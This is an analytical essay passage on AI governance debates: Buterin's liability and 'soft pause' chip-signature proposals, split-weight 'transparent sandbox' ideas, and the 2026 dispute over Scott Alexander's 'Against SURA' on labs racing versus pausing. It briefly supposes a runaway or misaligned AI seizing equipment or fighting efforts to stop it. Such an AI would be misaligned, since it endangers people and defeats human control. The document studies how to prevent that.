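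Large companies are doing better at finding and fixing flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and concluded that part of the criticism was based on a misreading. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

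So Buterin's optimism looks most justified where a company owns the code and can pay people to repair it. Nielsen's worry about public goods fits the open-source projects, which are the kind of software d/acc's supporters most want people to use. Slow repairs hadn't yet led to many known attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. This evidence doesn't disprove Buterin's prediction about software that developers check before release, but people still have to get through the years before such checks become normal.

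### Making someone pay for the damage

In January 2025 Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of his first essay concerned timing. If general AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the criticism goes, people can't rely only on speeding up good technology and must also slow down the bad. In response, he set out what he would support if AI was very dangerous and might be only five years away.

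Buterin was wary of ordinary regulation because it tends to fit the technology that exists when it is written. California's failed bill SB-1047 would have applied safety rules to models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, and the costs of newer models were shifting from training to use. He also thought militaries were the most likely source of a disaster, and that governments would exempt their own militaries from regulation.

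Buterin's first choice was legal liability, which lets people sue for damage without requiring lawmakers to predict how AI will work. He considered three groups who might have to pay.

Buterin put users first in line for liability because they decide exactly what the AI does. If they had to pay for harm, they would prefer tools that respond closely to their instructions over AI that acts by itself. He also thought that holding users liable would give companies less reason to keep models secret or spy on customers. Some users may be hard to hold liable because they are anonymous or have little money. Buterin replied that the average customer of an AI company isn't too small to sue, so companies would still want to sell products that kept their customers out of court.

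Buterin accepted that somebody with money must have a reason to be careful. That could be the deployer, who offers the AI as a service, or the developer, who builds it. Both have a lot of influence over how safe it is. Critics worry that holding developers liable would be unworkable for open-source models, since their developers can't control what others do with them. Buterin thought the problem was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. He saw liability as a tax on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they should have to use some of it for the public's purposes.

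His most original suggestion was to make owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment while causing a catastrophe. A company whose computers were easy to hack would then pay part of the damages. This is also his best answer to Nielsen's question about changing the market, because it would give banks, hospitals and laboratories a financial reason to pay for security, and perhaps for repairs to the open-source programs they depend on.

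Liability works poorly against the worst outcomes. A court can't award damages after everyone is dead, and a company that expects to end up either bankrupt or in control of the world has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Buterin acknowledged that liability wouldn't restrain militaries or anyone else above the law.

### A switch for the world's AI chips

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would support a soft pause, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thought a year of wartime effort could achieve as much as a century of complacency. People would use the time to build better defences, and the cut in computing power might also affect whether a runaway AI won a fast fight against people trying to stop it.

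One version relies on a trusted chip built into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all provided fresh digital signatures every week.

The signatures wouldn't name a particular machine, so any that kept one running would work for all the others. The bodies might still try to pass signatures secretly to a favoured army or company. To prevent this, the hardware could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where anyone could copy them. The bodies would then have to switch on everyone's hardware or nobody's. Buterin contrasted this with a pause that relies on legal orders, which governments could easily weaken with exemptions.

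To see how large such a cut would be, suppose that the world's AI computing power doubles every nine months. The number of years of growth that a cut undoes is then

0.75 × log₂(1 ÷ share left running)

A 90% cut takes about 3.3 doublings to reverse, so it undoes about two and a half years of growth. A 99% cut takes about 6.6 doublings and undoes about five years, or fewer if earlier growth was faster.

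AI wouldn't go back that far, because researchers would keep what they had learned about using chips efficiently. The pause could also end with a jump in available computing power. If the world's stock of chips kept doubling every nine months through a two-year pause, there would be about six times as much when the signatures resumed as when they stopped.

Whether the soft pause avoids the central control Buterin warns about depends mostly on the signers. They would have much less power than an international body that owned the only superintelligence, since they couldn't use the chips or decide who did. But he doesn't say who would appoint them. Because all three must sign, any one of them could start a pause alone, and it would take all three to end it. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can also veto its decisions, but a veto there usually leaves things as they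 are, while a refusal to sign would shut down AI services around the world within a week. As economies came to depend on those services, the threat of refusing would give each signer a lot of leverage.

Enforcement is just as hard. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, quoted a critic who called the idea naive unless military force backed it. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. He suggested random inspections. A government that secretly made chips without the lock would keep its AI running when everyone else's stopped, and could become the single controller he fears. In July 2025, Buterin wrote that militaries would push hard for exemptions from any treaty on advanced hardware, and that AI progress confined to militaries might increase the danger.

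Buterin leaves out consumer hardware to avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops. He thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would also discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops. Excluding consumer hardware limits how long a pause could work, because he expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. He calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps.

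Chips made before the rule would be outside it too, unless someone could add the lock later. At the same rate of growth, if every new industrial chip had the lock and nobody retired the old ones, unlocked chips would take about two and a half years to shrink to a tenth of the total. A refusal to sign couldn't produce even a 90% cut until then, so governments would have to require the locks years before they saw the warning signs that might justify using them.

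## The 2026 dispute over whether safety-minded labs should race ahead

A worldwide pause needs governments to agree, and until they do, people who work on AI have to decide what to do. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who had helped write AI 2027, argued against safety-minded companies stopping on their own in *Against SURA*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many people who share his fear of superintelligence disagreed. Buterin joined them on 28 November, although he had counted Alexander among his top five heroes since his teens.

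### SURA, Plan A and Plan C

Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for a position he rejects. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. According to Alexander, supporters of SURA think the only ethical course is to stop and warn the world, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". They want any company that cares about alignment (making AI act on human values) to stop, even if it expects competitors to carry on. They want its employees to quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their employer is morally better than the others. They also want any country that takes the danger seriously to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects a country like China to keep racing.

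Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, uses the name for the narrower idea that someone at a frontier AI company who believes the company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave at once and explain why to the world's media and governments. Someone can believe this without wanting the United States to give up AI unilaterally, so an argument against the country doing that doesn't settle whether an engineer should resign.

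Plan A, Alexander's first choice, covers any plan that works towards a global pause. He draws on AI 2040, a published set of plans that includes its own Plan A. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the rules for AI chips in AI 2040's Plan A. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, software on the chips would let either China or the United States stop the chips from working at any time. Buterin's soft pause would give a similar switch to international bodies instead of two rival governments.

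Plan C covers what people do if there is no global pause. Alexander hopes that the companies most concerned about alignment would in that case agree to pause among themselves. They would release their AI "at the last possible moment", a phrase Buterin quotes, before competitors that were still racing beat them.

Buterin summarizes Plan C in four steps. Safety-minded companies race today to widen their lead as much as possible. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together. They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as they can, and release it just before the others catch up. Alexander presents Plan C as a fallback, but the first step in Buterin's summary is something companies are already doing.

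### What stopping might cost

Alexander thinks a global pause is the best option but probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chances depends on Plan C. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, a pause requires public awareness, informed politicians and technology to verify compliance, while Plan C requires leading companies full of people who care about alignment, the same people SURA asks to leave.

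A simple formula shows what the disagreement turns on:

chance of a good outcome = p × a + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the chance of a global pause, a is the chance that things go well with one, and c is the chance that they go well without one. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 20%, a is 90% and c is 50%. Each percentage point that SURA adds to p then raises the overall chance that things go well by 0.4 points, and each point it takes off c lowers it by about 0.8. To break even, SURA would have to raise the chance of a pause by two points for every point it took from Plan C's chance of success. If c were only 10%, it would have to raise it by roughly one point. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause therefore risk much less by supporting SURA.

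The economics blogger Nicholas Decker explains why a lead might raise c. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he writes that companies can reduce the risk by spending more on monitoring or by delaying when something looks dangerous. Both are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. He expects that if the leaders stopped, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. He also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that this didn't affect his views.

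Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for a world without a pause, and thinks this is Alexander's best point. But he doubts that SURA lowers c. He says extreme versions might, but he expects reasonable ones to help Plan C on balance, though he admits he can't be sure. They could help because a company whose best researchers might quit in public has a reason to keep its safety promises. Mowshowitz also points out that even if a mixture of efforts is right for the world as a whole, that doesn't settle which effort any one person or group should join.

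Alexander argues that SURA makes sense only if some combination of four assumptions is true: alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that SURA could be right even if all four were false, and he doesn't think they all are. He is unsure how hard alignment is, but he thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. He also puts the burden of proof on those who keep building something that might kill everyone.

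### A rule that works when everyone follows it

Buterin's objection starts from morality rather than probabilities. He says he has only medium confidence in his essay, and thinks anyone more confident about where AI is going is "totally crazy". He compares Alexander's plan with a post by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, which he found openly domineering and nationalistic. Alexander is far more careful and reluctant, but Buterin thinks the two recommend much the same thing, because both say that powerful AI is dangerous, that their own side is the good one, and that it should therefore build the AI first.

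Buterin's test is a version of the golden rule, which he says he learned largely from Scott Alexander's essays of the 2010s. People should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander's essay "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons" distinguished symmetric weapons from asymmetric ones. Violence is symmetric, because a bad person's punch hurts as much as a good person's. Emotional rhetoric is also symmetric, since it served both Martin Luther King and Hitler. Logical debate is asymmetric, because under good conditions the side that is right can produce better evidence. Alexander wrote that without asymmetric weapons, people can at best hope to win by coincidence.

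A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon by this definition. More chips and better researchers help a careless company as much as a careful one, and being first does not make a company more likely to be good.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's view that if several labs adopt Plan C, each could come to see faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat, even if all of them say they are protecting the public. A lab that speeds up in response would give its competitors another reason to do the same. The dangerous moment would then come sooner, leaving less time for alignment, even if no lab's lead grew. Buterin also doubts that the winner could keep control of its AI under such pressure, or that anyone can separate an AI's safety from its capabilities as cleanly as the plan requires.

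Alexander could answer that this depends on how one states the rule. "Seek a pause, and keep going only if others refuse" works much better when everyone follows it than "race if you think you are the good side", which works badly, provided that labs judge each other accurately. Buterin doubts their judgment because in many conflicts both sides have good grounds for thinking they are right. He quotes a Chinese podcast about the Bitcoin block size dispute, which describes tragedy as two right things colliding, so that one must die for the other to survive. If conflicts usually look like that from inside, a lab's sincere belief in its good intentions is poor evidence that it should win.

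Buterin thinks racing looks wrong on either of two common views of AI. If AI will be about as important as the industrial revolution, he thinks people will naturally want all humanity to share it. If it could destroy the world within three years, he thinks they will naturally be horrified that people who believe this are building it at full speed. This second reaction is a moral intuition and doesn't answer Alexander's claim that someone worse would build it anyway.

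### A small coalition and its promises

Buterin thinks San Francisco Bay Area AI culture has moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he contrasts the newer thinking with older ideals of open-source software, decentralized cryptography and internet protocols that anyone can use without permission. People now argue about which company, country or elite should control AI. He expects that pressure to stay ahead will reward secrecy and shrink the group considered trustworthy, until a few executives, policy advisers and officials make the decisions.

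EconoTimes describes a harsher version of Plan C than Buterin's four steps. In the EconoTimes version, the winner tries to stop rivals' work worldwide, solves alignment in private and shares the gains later. This would lead directly to the single controller Buterin has warned against since 2023. His four steps are less drastic, but they still let one or a few companies decide what counts as aligned with human values.

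The promise to share the gains doesn't reassure Buterin. According to EconoTimes, he says the leading labs' redistribution plans focus on people in their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. An American whose job disappears can at least vote for politicians who might tax an American AI company, while a Nigerian has no such vote and no contract to take to court.

This is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on the winner's generosity, but SURA doesn't fix it. If the careful companies stopped and a less careful one won, the Nigerian would have no stronger claim against the new winner. Forcing the winner to share would take a treaty, or enough independent power abroad that the winner had to bargain.

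Buterin had already complained about how AI companies talk about safety. According to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he said Anthropic's criticism of open-source competitors points to a system where "rules are crafted by the strongest". He feared that people would no longer be able to distinguish AI safety from the belief that one's own company or country deserves to run the world.

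### Sharing the weights or splitting them

Buterin would rather spread defensive AI tools widely enough that nobody has a decisive advantage. This applies d/acc to the AI race and explains his sympathy for labs in China and elsewhere that release open weights. These labs publish their models' trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run the models. He has a hard time taking seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers" who train their models on the answers of closed ones. EconoTimes reports that he thinks open weights can reduce closed labs' advantage and give more people the means of defence.

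The main objection is that open weights also help attackers. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse a request or cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a published model, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. Buterin reportedly answers that defenders get the tools too. That helps where defenders can act as fast as attackers, but AI has so far found software flaws much faster than people have fixed them. An open model that could help design a virus would belong in the same category as mail-order DNA under Buterin's own test for d/acc.

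Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argued for keeping closed models ahead of open ones. Writing on 3 December, just after the US government warned about advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, he expected AI to gain abilities nobody had planned for. He thought some might have terrifying consequences, especially if American firms' closed models didn't have a large lead. A lead would give people time to repair their systems before anyone could download models with the same abilities.

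In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open model about three months behind the best closed ones available to the public. A lab's unreleased models may be further ahead, and a three-month lead could mean a very large difference in ability if progress became fast enough. But if the lead at the critical moment were three months, Plan C would allow at most three months of work on alignment, and Kokotajlo expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. The figure therefore counts against both Plan C and relying on closed models to give defenders much time.

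Buterin also considers what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence was coming and more opposed to open weights. His "transparent sandbox" seems to be a proposal for that case. According to EconoTimes, a powerful model's weights would be stored in physically separate places under different jurisdictions, making it harder for any one organization to hold the complete set. For example, two countries might each hold half of the model's layers. Neither could run the model alone, because every answer has to pass through all the layers.

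Splitting a model's weights between two countries would let people use a powerful model without handing it to a single owner or to everyone. Either country could shut the model down, but the two could still agree to use it against a third. Either one might also steal the other's half, or train a replacement for it with less effort than training a whole model from scratch. The arrangement therefore needs inspections and some trust between governments, as a global pause does. It looks more useful for running a model that several countries have built together than for restraining a company that already has all the weights.

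### Surrender, or a doomsday device

Alexander replied that Buterin had blamed him for something he doesn't want. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the reply. Alexander's first choice is for everyone, governments included, to agree on a mutual pause. His second is for the companies that care most about alignment to arrange one among themselves. He accepts that they might fail, but denies that a failed attempt at a fair bargain obliges the better side to give up.

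Alexander says war is evil and that countries should take extreme pains to avoid it. He still wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, good people to desert its army, or good arms manufacturers to stop supplying it. The country, its soldiers and its suppliers correspond quite closely to the country, lab employees and labs in his definition of SURA. He would also like everyone to sign a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think any country should give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs. He makes the same point about voting for the less bad of two political parties, and about good people staying on Twitter.

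These are good answers to anyone who thinks that refusing to disarm unilaterally is always immoral. A rule of seeking peace, but defending yourself if others refuse it, can work when everyone follows it. Alexander grants that none of the comparisons is perfect. Their weakness is that Ukraine's weapons don't threaten to kill every Ukrainian, and a nuclear warhead can sit unused for decades, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might kill people without anyone deciding to use it.

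Pace's analogies illustrate this danger. In one, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would end all human life. Badistan is secretly building enough to threaten everyone and seize power, and Thirdistan starts doing the same so that it can seize power first and then disarm Badistan. In another, a social media platform is so addictive that its users are dying, and some people build an equally deadly competitor, promising to make it safe once everyone has joined. In a third, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's, and Pace asks whether an employee should stay.

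In Pace's remaining example, which is about power, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. Most people would say it should arrest them. Alexander could reply that this government is strong enough to stop both groups, which is what he wants from Plan A, and that the hard question is what to do when nobody is strong enough to stop both.

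Whether a lab should race depends partly on how much safer its AI would be than a competitor's. If a careful lab's superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone and a careless lab's had a 50% chance, it would be much better for the careful lab to get there first. If the figures were 40% and 50%, the benefit would be much smaller, and the careful lab might cancel it out by making superintelligence arrive sooner. Alexander's comparisons fit the first case better, and Pace's fit the second.

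### Stopping first

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks the argument about surrender misses a better option. He says Alexander attacks a strawman, and that Alexander admits this deep in his post. A company could stop training frontier models, and perhaps small-scale capabilities research too, then resume if its pause didn't lead others to pause. During the pause, it would move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone, and would offer to strengthen it later with other companies and governments.

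If the company had a three-month lead and paused for a month while its competitors carried on, it would lose about a third of that lead and still be ahead. The loss would matter, but Plan C would still be workable.

Irving also disputes Alexander's game theory. A company that promised to pause if others did would later have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' behaviour and intentions, which Irving says companies tend not to do. Even if such promises seem easier to get than an immediate pause by one company, companies that wait for clear proof that the others have stopped may all keep going, though they would all prefer to stop. If one company stops first, the others can respond to that.

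If each company would rather pause with everyone else than race alone, one visible pause might be enough to start a general one. But if a competitor would rather race while others pause, it will use the time to catch up, and the first company will have to resume. Irving's plan needs a way to recognize such a competitor quickly, which brings back part of the problem of ambiguous evidence. The plan still passes Buterin's test, because if every lab followed it, they would all stop.

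### Danger and power

Irving's argument for pausing doesn't depend on who would control a safe superintelligence. Mowshowitz's criticism of Alexander is mainly about building something that might kill everyone, and his preference for a large American lead conflicts with Buterin's sympathy for Chinese open-weight labs. Pace comes closer to Buterin when he uses the examples of Mexico and Thirdistan to condemn people who seize power with a promise to use it well. But he also assumes that a legitimate authority should stop them, and he doesn't ask for power to be spread more widely. Decker wants leading companies to have some market power because it lets them pay for safety.

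The difference affects what each of them could accept. A pause run by Washington and Beijing would address much of the objection to building dangerous AI, but Buterin could still question whether everyone else had agreed to it. Publishing the weights of the best models would address more of his objection to concentrated power, but it would remove the lead that Mowshowitz thinks protects people. EconoTimes reports that Buterin presents SURA as one option for individuals who think frontier work is too dangerous, alongside quieter ones such as leaving the field with dignity or working entirely on projects that benefit society.
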